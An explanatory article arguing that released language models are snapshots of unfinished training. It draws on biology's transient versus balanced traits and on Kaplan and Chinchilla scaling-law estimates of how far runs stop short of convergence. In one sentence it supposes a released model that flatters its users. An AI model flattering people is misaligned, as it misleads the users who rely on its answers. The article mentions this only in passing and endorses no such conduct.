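# Released AI models as snapshots of unfinished training

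## What does it mean to say a released model is unfinished?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Developers usually stop training when a budget or a data set runs out, even though more training would still change the model. The released model is a snapshot of that unfinished process, and another month of the same training might have erased some of its behaviour. Researchers disagree about how common such temporary behaviour is.

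### From random weights to a release

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the network reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. Engineers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it over the rest of the run, a decrease called learning-rate decay. Large moves make fast progress but leave the weights fluctuating, and the smaller moves late in the run let the loss settle lower.

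Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learned to predict text, processing about 8 million tokens per step. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a smooth curve towards a tenth of its peak. The team planned that curve for 5.93 trillion tokens, one full pass (an epoch) through the data, but ended the stage at 5.5 trillion. Two shorter stages on selected text followed, and the three together took about 47 days. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, took about nine more. The team trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement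 learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. The sequence of states the model passes through is its training trajectory. Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and has published 267 of them for one model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Most companies publish only the last checkpoint or none. Even with open models, researchers tend to study a small sample of checkpoints, weighted towards the start of training. For Pythia, a suite of models built for research, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists eleven checkpoints from the first 512 steps but only one every 10,000 steps later in the run. Researchers using that sample would miss a behaviour that appeared and disappeared between two of the later checkpoints.

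A developer releases a model by publishing its final weights or opening access to them. The weights are then frozen, so conversations with users do not change them.

### The argument in steps

1. Training runs stop before convergence, the state in which further training on the same data and objective no longer changes the quantity one is watching.
2. Some behaviours that are present partway through training disappear later, although nobody has changed the data or the objective.
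3. So a behaviour seen in a released model may be one of these, and its presence does not show that training favours it in the long run.

A *transient behaviour* arises in training and would be lost if the same training continued. An *equilibrium behaviour* is one that the same training would maintain, and would restore after a disturbance. Biologists make a similar distinction between temporary traits and traits that selection maintains.

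The three steps show only that a behaviour *may* be temporary. How much that should worry anyone depends partly on when behaviours vanish and how common such losses are among the behaviours people care about. If behaviours vanish only in the first hundredth of a run, a model released at the end has little left to lose. Noise can also pass for a real loss. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, and averages scores over the second half of training because the differences between models, typically a few points, are smaller than the swings between checkpoints of a single run. A drop in score from one checkpoint to the next is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour has faded.

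### Convergence of what?

Step 1 is ambiguous because the loss, the weights and the behaviour can each converge without the others.

Suppose a toy model estimates the temperature from two thermometers by multiplying each reading by a weight and adding the results. In the training data both thermometers are always right, so any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect answer. If the weights start at 0.8 and −0.2, each training step changes both by the same amount, because the two readings are identical. After a few dozen steps the weights reach 1 and 0, and the loss has converged.

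Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, here one part in ten thousand. When it is added, the error corrections hold the sum at almost exactly 1 while the gap between the two weights slowly closes. After 10,000 more steps the weights are about 0.68 and 0.32, and eventually both are close to 0.5.

Then the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 on a day when the temperature is 20 degrees. The model saved when the loss went flat answers 20, the model saved 10,000 steps later answers about 13.7, and the fully converged model answers 10. Ignoring the second thermometer was a transient behaviour. Relying on both equally is an equilibrium behaviour, since the same training would bring the weights back to 0.5 each if someone reset them to 1 and 0. The loss curve is flat throughout, and a test in which the thermometers agree would not distinguish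 the three models. The transient behaviour is the better one in this example, so a temporary behaviour is not necessarily a bad one.

Behaviour can also stop changing before the loss does. If users ask the toy model only whether the temperature is below freezing, its answers may be right long before its error in degrees stops shrinking. Only convergence of the weights ensures that the loss and the behaviour also converge, because the weights determine both.

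A network's weights can keep changing after its performance has converged. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened when training resumed for ten epochs on five image classifiers whose performance had already converged. The weights kept moving at a roughly constant speed, further and further from where they had been. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) had earlier reported large movements through flat regions, where many different settings of the weights give equal loss. This need not be a problem for anyone who cares only about performance. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) proves a link between the long-run stability of training and performance on new data, without assuming that the weights ever stop changing.

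The gap between loss and behaviour matters more here. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The models' accuracy on other tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off near that minimum. They used artificial text because reaching the minimum on real text took too much computing, which is some support for step 1. By contrast, *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) examines BERT-type models, an older kind of language model, over 2 million training steps. Performance on many tasks had stabilised by step 20,000, 1% of the way through.

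A finished run's loss curve may look flat at the end partly because the learning rate shrinks on a schedule, which slows changes to the weights whether or not they have converged. A released model is therefore a snapshot taken after engineers have deliberately slowed training, and a mid-run checkpoint is a poor stand-in for it. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens, each with its own full schedule, against checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints understated what the models with full schedules could do.

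### Who treats models as snapshots?

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call models "snapshots of time-evolving processes", a view that one of them, Naomi Saphra, had put forward in a 2023 essay. They object that when a model misbehaves, developers patch it with more post-training or filters, and researchers dissect the finished weights. They would rather ask why the model developed the behaviour in the first place. They measure progress by what the answers would let people do, from predicting a property before a run ends, to correcting a run that is going wrong, to designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. Developers already routinely predict the loss of a large run by fitting curves to small ones, but predicting biases, capabilities and safety-relevant behaviour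 is mostly not routine.

One of their examples fits step 3 closely. Some neurons in trained networks respond to a single class of output. Studies found that these neurons harm performance and are a vestige of early training, though researchers had once hoped they would be key to explaining how networks work. Anyone who looked only at the finished network would have taken them for part of how it works. Biderman and colleagues also cite findings that models gradually forget text from earlier in the run unless it appears again, and that memorisation scores jump at the end. So part of what a released model can recite depends on when its developers stopped training it. The position paper gives no estimate of how much of a model's behaviour is temporary, but its case for studying training would hold even if the share were small.

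Robert Kirk, of University College London, drew a more specific conclusion from unfinished training in an Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*. Suppose several teams fine-tune the same pre-trained model (train it briefly on a narrower task), with different random starting points and the data in a different order. The process is path-independent if they all end up with roughly the same model, and path-dependent if the result depends on those random differences. Kirk's indicator is *linear mode connectivity*, which means that the loss never gets worse along a straight line from one fine-tuned model's weights to another's. Models connected in this way tend to rely on similar mechanisms and handle unfamiliar inputs alike. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often fail this test, while copies of RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in much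 longer pre-training on more data, pass it.

He inferred from this that the largest language models, which are trained for a single epoch and are therefore far from convergence, would behave like BERT, with each fine-tuning run producing a model that works differently inside. He suggested that this happens because an unfinished model has many features that would serve the new task about equally well, whereas longer pre-training makes one set stand out.

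Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and labelled it speculative, and the evidence covers only a few small models. He also assumed that single-epoch training was compute-optimal, meaning that it used the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, but this premise is now outdated. The compute-optimal mix is roughly 20 tokens per weight, while *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports hundreds to thousands for recent production systems. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per weight and still made only one pass through its data. Kirk expected models trained for longer relative to their size to fine-tune more consistently, so by his reasoning the effect should be weaker now.

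Path dependence and transience are different properties, though both are reasons to watch early training. The LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and takes this to imply that early interventions can strongly affect the final model. Such effects could be permanent, whereas a transient behaviour might appear and vanish on the same schedule in every run.

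The opposing view is that a model's main abilities and habits form early, and that late training mostly makes them more accurate without replacing them.

### Why it matters when the weights are frozen

The fact that a released model is unfinished doesn't change how it behaves for the people using it today. If it flatters them, it makes no practical difference to them whether training on another trillion tokens would have fixed that. The same is true for a safety test whose only purpose is to decide whether this model is fit for release.

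Problems arise when people generalise from "this model does X" to "models trained this way do X", and then predict the behaviour of the next model or of one trained for longer. Those predictions depend on how further training would have changed the model.

Some developers continue training models they have already released. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model for another 21 days. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, so the first score had greatly understated what that training recipe could achieve. The model card of AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* describes a similar extension of the smaller model by about one epoch. Instruction following and safety improved while reasoning held steady, so the released model had been closer to convergence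 in reasoning than in the other two.

In both cases the same training continued, as the definition of a transient behaviour requires. Many successor models do not meet that condition. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, built the model by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how K2.5 was then trained further, mostly on code, to produce the coding model Composer 2. If a habit of Kimi K2 is missing from its successors, the new data may have removed it, so the comparison cannot show that the habit would have disappeared if the original training had continued.

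## How do biologists tell transient traits from equilibrium traits?

A living population is also a snapshot of an ongoing process, and biologists have long had to work out which of its traits will last. In 1940, the English geneticist E. B. Ford gave them the basic terms. He defined polymorphism as two or more distinct forms of a species occurring in the same place, with even the rarest too common for new mutations alone to explain. In a *transient polymorphism*, one gene variant is replacing another, and both forms are present only until the replacement is complete. In a *balanced polymorphism*, selection maintains both forms.

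### Moths and malaria

The peppered moth is the standard example of a transient polymorphism. Most of these moths were once pale and speckled, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered bark. In the nineteenth century, soot killed the lichen and blackened the trees around Britain's industrial towns, and a dark form became the majority there. After the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s, the lichen grew back and the pale form returned. Near Cambridge, dark moths fell from 12% of the wild catch in 2001 to 1% in 2007, as Cook, Grant and colleagues report in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Someone who trapped moths only in 2001 might have mistaken the dark ones for a stable minority.

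The sickle-cell variant of a human haemoglobin gene is the standard example of a balanced polymorphism. Everyone has two copies of the gene. Two sickle-cell copies cause a severe anaemia that, without treatment, usually kills in childhood. A single copy does little harm and cuts the risk of severe malaria about tenfold, according to *Haplotype Analyses of Haemoglobin C and Haemoglobin S*. The same paper puts the variant at about 10% of gene copies in many malarial regions. Each generation loses sickle-cell copies when children with two of them die, and loses normal copies when people without the variant die of malaria.

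Ford's first category is broader than transient behaviour in a neural network, which has to disappear while the training stays the same. The dark moths lost their advantage because people changed the surroundings. But the woods near Cambridge were already clean in 2001, so the last stage of the decline also fits the narrower definition.

### One census, two explanations

Suppose a survey finds a gene variant at 11%. A replacement could produce that figure, and so could a balance.

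In the replacement case, the organism is haploid, meaning it has one copy of each gene. Carriers of the variant leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the variant to go from 1% to 99% of the population, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln(9,801) / ln(1.01), or about 920 generations. The variant passes 11% after about 250 generations.

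A balance can arise in an organism with two copies of each gene when individuals with one normal copy and one copy of the variant are the fittest. In this example, their fitness is 1, compared with 0.9 for individuals with two normal copies and 0.2 for those with two copies of the variant. Let *q* be the variant's frequency. If mating is random, a copy of the variant has a chance *q* of being paired with another, so its average fitness is 1 − 0.8*q*. The average for a normal copy is 1 − 0.1(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 1/9, or about 11%. The variant declines above that frequency and spreads below it, so it will stay at about 11% for as long as the three fitness values stay the same.

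One census cannot separate these cases, but further observations can:

| | Variant on its way up | Balanced variant |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 11% | 11% |
| 10 generations later | 12% | 11% |
| 50 generations later | 17% | 11% |
| 10 generations after an experimenter raises it to 20% | 22% | 13% |

The second survey may not help much if it comes too soon, because a sample of 1,000 gene copies has a random error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the change over ten generations.

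### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Ford's balance concerns the variants that happen to be present. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a stricter concept, the *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS). A strategy here is an inherited rule of behaviour, and it is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly all of the population follows it.

Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, sets out the conditions. Write F(A, B) for the fitness of an individual that plays A against a partner that plays B. The resident strategy R is an ESS if, for every alternative M, one of these holds:

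- F(R, R) is greater than F(M, R), so M does worse against residents than they do against each other.
- F(R, R) equals F(M, R), but F(R, M) is greater than F(M, M), so M loses out as soon as it is common enough to meet itself.

Two animals can each search for food or idle, and if either searches, both gain food worth 3. Searching lowers the searcher's payoff by 2, or each animal's by 1 if both search. Neither a population of searchers nor one of idlers is stable, because a lone idler among searchers gets 3 while they get 2 from each other, and a lone searcher among idlers gets 1 while they get 0. The ESS is to search half the time. Against a partner who does that, searching and idling both average 1.5, so the first ESS condition is a tie and stability depends on the second. The second holds because residents average 2.5 against an animal that always searches, which gets only 2 against its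 own kind, and 0.5 against an animal that always idles, which gets 0 against its own kind.

An ESS keeps out newcomers, but evolution does not necessarily lead to it. Van Cleve calls a trait *convergence stable* if populations that start near it evolve towards it. Some ESSs are not convergence stable. A population that started at one would stay, but a population that started nearby would evolve further away. Theorists call these "Garden of Eden" strategies because no earlier population could have evolved into them. A trait can also be convergence stable without being an ESS, so that selection draws a population towards it and then splits the population into two forms on either side. A trait with both properties is the nearest counterpart to an equilibrium behaviour.

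### The streetcar and its final stop

Population geneticists objected that the ESS leaves out the genes. In a sexual species with several interacting genes, the available variants may be unable to produce the ESS, or reproduction may keep breaking up the combinations that would produce it. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* recounts how Ilan Eshel, a mathematician, spent years arguing that the two approaches were compatible because they dealt with different processes. The geneticists' models described how a fixed set of variants settles down, while the ESS applied to the longer period over which new mutations keep changing the set.

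In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The genetic variants available at the time determine where each temporary stop is. The population can stay there for a long time, until a mutation arises that does better and the population moves on. At the final stop, no possible mutation does better, and biologists can describe the population by its traits, without mentioning genes.

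By this standard, the 11% balance in the worked example is only temporary. In every generation some individuals have two copies of the same variant, which lowers average fitness to 0.91. If a mutation produced a third variant that gave a fitness of 1 in any combination, it would spread by almost 10% per generation at first and eventually replace both of the others.

A less harmful alternative to the sickle-cell variant may exist in West Africa. Haemoglobin C is another variant of the same gene, and two copies of it cause only mild anaemia. *Resistance to malaria in humans* treats it, like sickle-cell, as a malaria-resistance variant. The sickle-cell equilibrium, biology's standard example of a lasting one, may therefore be stable only against the mutations that have arisen so far.

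Eshel, Marcus Feldman and others proved that, under certain conditions, if a population is at a final stop and so resists every possible new mutation, its average behaviour is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Conversely, a temporary stop that produces an ESS is also a final stop. The proof covers large populations whose members pair up at random and choose between two behaviours, with fitness depending linearly on how often they choose each. Mutations must also be rare enough for each one to spread or die out before the next arrives, a condition Van Cleve considers one of the hardest to relax. The result can already fail with three behaviours, because strategies can displace each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

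So a final stop need not exist. In the same journal issue as Hammerstein's paper, Franz Weissing argued in *Genetic versus phenotypic models of selection* that many interesting systems have no long-term stable equilibrium, and that even when one exists, it is unclear whether a series of gene replacements would reach it. *Elastic, not plastic species* argues that variants with harmful side effects may build up faster than new mutations can remove the constraints they create, and that the fossil record suggests a population usually stays at its current stop unless a new species forms. If that is right, a stop that is temporary in theory can still last a very long time.

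### The phenotypic gambit

Biologists who study animals in the field seldom know which genes underlie a behaviour. They usually get around this with what Alan Grafen called the *phenotypic gambit*. They treat the trait as if a single gene in a haploid population controlled it, assume that all the alternatives have already arisen and been exposed to selection, and calculate which one would prevail. If the animals behave as predicted, the biologists conclude that selection favours the behaviour, and for the reason in the model.

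This reasoning assumes that the population is at or near equilibrium. It can mislead when that assumption is false, as the dark moths show. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* notes that dark moths were at a disadvantage in unpolluted areas even where they made up as much as 80% of the population. A biologist who relied on the gambit there would have looked for an advantage that dark wings did not have in clean woodland.

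Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, stresses in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that a gambit is an opening bet. He accepts that researchers may choose to study well-designed traits, but doubts that selection reliably produces them. Whether it does depends on how stable the environment is, how strong chance effects are, and how the genes are arranged. The gambit is still useful for generating hypotheses, but it cannot provide evidence that a population has reached equilibrium because it starts from that assumption.

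### Fifty thousand generations without a ceiling

Perhaps a population would reach equilibrium if conditions stayed constant for long enough. Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* comes closest to testing this. In 1988 he started twelve populations from a single strain, in flasks with a small amount of glucose. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it multiplies a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of bacteria that can later be revived. They measure fitness by growing the evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor and comparing their growth rates.

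Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski published the fitness record for the first 50,000 generations in 2013. By then the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in these contests. Most of the gain had come early, so the curve looked as if it was levelling off. The team compared two formulas for it, where W is relative fitness, t is time in generations, and a and b are constants fitted to the data:

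- A hyperbola, W = 1 + at / (t + b), which approaches a ceiling of 1 + a.
- A power law, W = (1 + bt)^a, which slows down but has no ceiling.

The power law fitted better. When the team fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements well, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. With the fitted exponent near 0.1, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.25. No experiment can rule out a ceiling far beyond the data, but none appeared in 50,000 generations under an unchanging routine. The populations also don't meet one of the conditions for a final stop, because several helpful mutations often spread at once and compete with each other.

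The biggest single change came after about 31,500 generations, when bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate. The flasks contain citrate as well as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present, and microbiologists rely on this inability to help identify the species. A researcher who ended the experiment at generation 30,000 would have had good reason to call the inability permanent.

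### Systems that only look settled

Bacterial fitness showed a visible upward trend, but ecologists have found that a system can show no trend for a long time and then change abruptly, even though nothing outside it has changed. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) calls this a long transient. By its definition, all the parameters, such as birth and death rates, stay constant. The system either stays in an apparently stable pattern and then shifts quickly to another, or changes so slowly that it is hard to notice. "Long" means much longer than a generation, or than any natural rhythm of the pattern itself.

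In one model biologists describe, a population swings between high and low numbers for dozens of generations, then moves quickly to much smaller swings around a different average. Nothing in the model is random, so the shift was bound to happen from the start. In another model, random disturbances push a population back and forth between two levels, with long stays at each. An observer who watched for less time than a typical stay would easily mistake the current level for the final state.

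The simplest mechanism is an unstable balance, like a pencil standing on its point. If a population starts near such a balance, its distance from the balance grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, so the time it spends nearby is proportional to 1/λ. Suppose a population starts 0.1% away and observers notice the change at 10%. That hundredfold increase takes 46 years if λ is 0.1 per year and 460 years if λ is 0.01, long enough that several generations of ecologists could see no change.

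It is harder to show that a real ecosystem is in a long transient than to show it in a model, because a real ecosystem's surroundings rarely stay constant. Morozov and colleagues nonetheless regard settled ecosystems as the exception. They cite G. Evelyn Hutchinson's puzzle about plankton: many species live together on a few shared resources, although simple theories of competition predict that most should die out. One answer is that competition has not yet eliminated them. The distinction also affects how managers explain a fishery's collapse. If the water has warmed past a threshold, they can look for a cause in the recent past, but if a long transient has ended, there may be no recent cause.

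### Four ways to test a trait

The most direct test is to follow the trait over time. This worked within a few years for the moths, which were under strong selection and have a new generation every year. The test is much weaker for people. *The effect on the equilibrium sickle cell allele frequency* reports that the variant has stayed common in parts of Africa for several decades, but that is only one or two human generations, too few to reveal a slow replacement. A long transient would also look stable while it lasted.

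Biologists look for the force that maintains a trait or removes it. Michael Majerus did this for peppered moths by releasing 4,864 of them over six years in his garden near Cambridge. He put them on branches at night, and four hours after sunrise he checked which were gone. He found that 29% of the dark moths had disappeared, compared with 21% of the pale ones, and he saw birds eat about a quarter of those that vanished. Cook and colleagues, who analysed the results after his death, estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%), a difference large enough to explain the decline of the dark moths.

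For sickle-cell, researchers compare how common carriers are among malaria patients and among healthy people. *Resistance to malaria in humans* gives the carriers' advantage as *m*(1 − OR), where *m* is the death rate from malaria and OR is carriers' odds of having malaria relative to everyone else's. If malaria kills 10% of people and carriers have a tenth of the usual odds, the advantage is 0.09.

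Researchers can then check whether the force is strong enough to explain the frequency they observe. *1LocusSim a mobile-friendly simulator for teaching population genetics* assumes that malaria reduces the fitness of people without the variant by 15% and that two copies are always fatal, which gives an equilibrium frequency of 13%. That is close to the usual 10%, but in some places the variant reaches 24%. If two copies are fatal, an equilibrium at 24% requires people without the variant to lose 32% of their fitness, about twice as much. Protection against other infections might account for the difference.

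If a force maintains a trait, removing the force should make the trait fade, though perhaps not soon. *Loss of balancing selection in the βS globin locus* notes that nobody had previously reported a substantial decline in the sickle-cell variant, even where malaria had disappeared. This is less surprising because when a variant is rare, most copies are in people who have only one, where selection cannot act on them. Without malaria or medical care, a variant that is fatal in two copies would take about eight generations, or around 200 years, to fall from 13% to 6.5%.

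A third test is to disturb the trait and see whether it returns. Theodosius Dobzhansky did this with fruit flies that carried different arrangements of the same chromosome. He chose the starting frequencies of the arrangements in caged populations, and over the following generations the frequencies moved to particular levels and stayed there. For the variant in the worked example, raising the frequency from 11% to 20% would be more informative than cutting it to 5%. Only a balanced variant would decline from 20%, whereas the variant would climb back from 5% whether it was balanced or on its way to taking over.

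A trait that fails to return after being disrupted is harder to interpret, because the right mutations may not have been available. *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture*, a study of viruses that infect bacteria, points out that experimenters often disrupt a trait genetically and expect the best version to evolve again within 10 to 100 generations. The study avoided relying on new mutations by comparing viruses that already differed in how long they take to burst their host. Those with intermediate times left the most offspring.

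Finally, biologists can replay evolution from stored ancestors. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski did this in 2008 to find out why citrate use had taken so long to appear. If citrate use needed a single extremely rare mutation, bacteria from any point in the population's history should have been equally likely to acquire it. They revived frozen samples from many points and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, but later samples produced some. An earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made the ability easier to acquire.

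Those replays tested how the trait arose. Researchers could use the same freezer to test whether a trait lasts by restarting many populations from a sample that already has it, keeping the conditions the same, and counting how many lose it. Engineers can similarly resume training a model from a saved checkpoint.

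## How far short of convergence do training runs stop?

Further training can erase a behaviour only if it still changes the model. Researchers can estimate how much further the loss would fall after a run stops, because loss follows smooth curves that they can extend. By one estimate, Chinchilla, a model from 2022, stopped about 9% above the loss it would have reached with unlimited text. A later and better estimate is about 4%. Many recent models have trained on far more text and should be closer to their limits.

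### Why a fixed budget favours a larger model

The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. The small model improves faster per unit of compute at first, but it levels off at a higher loss. The large model would eventually do better, but the compute may run out long before it levels off. The best choice is a model between these extremes, large enough that it is still improving when training stops. Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, call this training to "optimality" rather than to "completion". They used up to 22% less compute by training a small model until its progress slowed, enlarging it, and continuing to train it.

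Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out where the best stopping point lies. They fitted this formula to the loss curves of many models:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N is the number of weights, S is the number of updates to them, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The term with N is the loss that a model of that size would reach at convergence. The term with S is the excess loss that remains after S updates.

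Making the model 1% larger lowers the converged loss by 0.077%, and training it for 1% more updates lowers the excess over that loss by 0.76%. Each change takes about 1% more computing, so a developer uses computing most efficiently when both changes would lower the loss by the same amount. By this formula, an efficient developer stops training when the excess is 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the converged loss, whatever the compute budget.

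Kaplan and colleagues compared compute-efficient training with training to within 2% of the converged loss, their estimate of common practice at the time. To reach the same loss, the efficient run uses a model 2.7 times larger but makes 7.7 times fewer updates, so it needs 65% less compute. GPT-3, built by OpenAI, where Kaplan's team worked, had 175 billion weights and trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

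### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers continued to recommend stopping training early, but they soon recommended using more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan's team had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

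Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate. Kaplan's team used one schedule for runs of every length, so they had to judge short runs by mid-run checkpoints, which understate how well a finished short run can perform. This distorted their estimate of the benefit of extra text.

To test their result, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computing as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

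The team also fitted a formula that gives a direct estimate of the distance to convergence:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss from the unpredictability of the text, which no model could remove. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights. B / D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training that has not converged.

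For Chinchilla, A / N^α is about 0.083 and the data term is about 0.163. Unlimited fresh text would shrink the data term to zero, leaving a loss of 1.69 + 0.083, or about 1.77. Chinchilla's loss is 0.163 (9.2%) higher than that. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a fully converged Chinchilla would typically give correct tokens about 18% more probability.

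A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would be closer to convergence. Its data term is 0.084, or 4.5% of its converged loss of 1.86. Each doubling of the data removes about 18% of the remaining data term, so halving the term takes about 12 times as much data.

### The corrected constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. They recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts, then refitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

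The new constants cut the estimated gaps by more than half. The table shows estimates from both sets of constants for four cases. The figures for GPT-3 and Olmo 3 are rough because those models were trained on different text than Chinchilla was. The Olmo row covers only the first stage of pre-training.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Gap, 2022 constants | Gap, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
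| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Small model (example) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The original constants were wrong for two reasons. Hoffmann's paper rounded them, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters when D is in the trillions. The unrounded constants give gaps of 8.0% for Chinchilla and 3.9% for the small model, so rounding explains less than a quarter of the difference. The larger error arose because the program fitting the formula stopped before it converged, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed.

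The 2024 constants deserve more trust. They imply that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per weight, which matches the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper and the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70, which would mean that Chinchilla was badly undertrained.

Under either set of constants, the runs stop before the loss converges, but the two sets give very different estimates of how much more training convergence would take. Reducing Chinchilla's gap to 1% would take about 2,800 times as much text under the original constants and 43 times as much under the new ones.

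Even the better figures are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is 40% of Chinchilla's estimated data term. The Chinchilla formula also assumes the data term is the same for large and small models. *Skaling* (2026) tests a rival formula in which model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the rival formula's error in predicting the effect of more data was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula, though the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. An estimate for 15 trillion tokens extrapolates to 30 times the largest data set in Hoffmann's experiments, and an estimate for unlimited text extrapolates further.

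A gap of a few per cent is also larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can remove. Without E, the data term makes up 48% to 66% of Chinchilla's loss and 15% to 32% of the small model's, depending on the constants. The rest comes from having too few weights, which longer training would not fix.

### Why developers now train for longer

A ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. That compute, per token, is proportional to the model's size. Many open models are therefore smaller than the compute-optimal size, as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out. Developers make up for the smaller size by training on more text, a practice called overtraining. The two Olmo 3 models, with about 172 and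 850 tokens per weight, are examples.

Under the 2024 constants, a compute-optimal model would need about 33 billion weights and 660 billion tokens to match the loss of the 8-billion-weight model in the table. The smaller model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train but only a quarter as much to run on each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token and running the model takes about two, so the smaller model uses less compute in total once users have put about 12 trillion tokens through it.

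An "overtrained" model has used more compute than a larger model would have needed to reach the same loss, but it may still be short of convergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per weight is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Even at 1,875 tokens per weight, the formula predicts a gap between a model's loss and its loss at convergence.

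Developers still stop, because the returns keep shrinking. Training the small model in the table on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would cost twice as much and lower its loss by less than 1%, whichever constants one uses. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a survey of efficient training, describe the usual rule as ending training when another unit of computing would improve the model too little to be worth its price. The stopping point therefore depends on the price of computing, whether or not any behaviour has settled.

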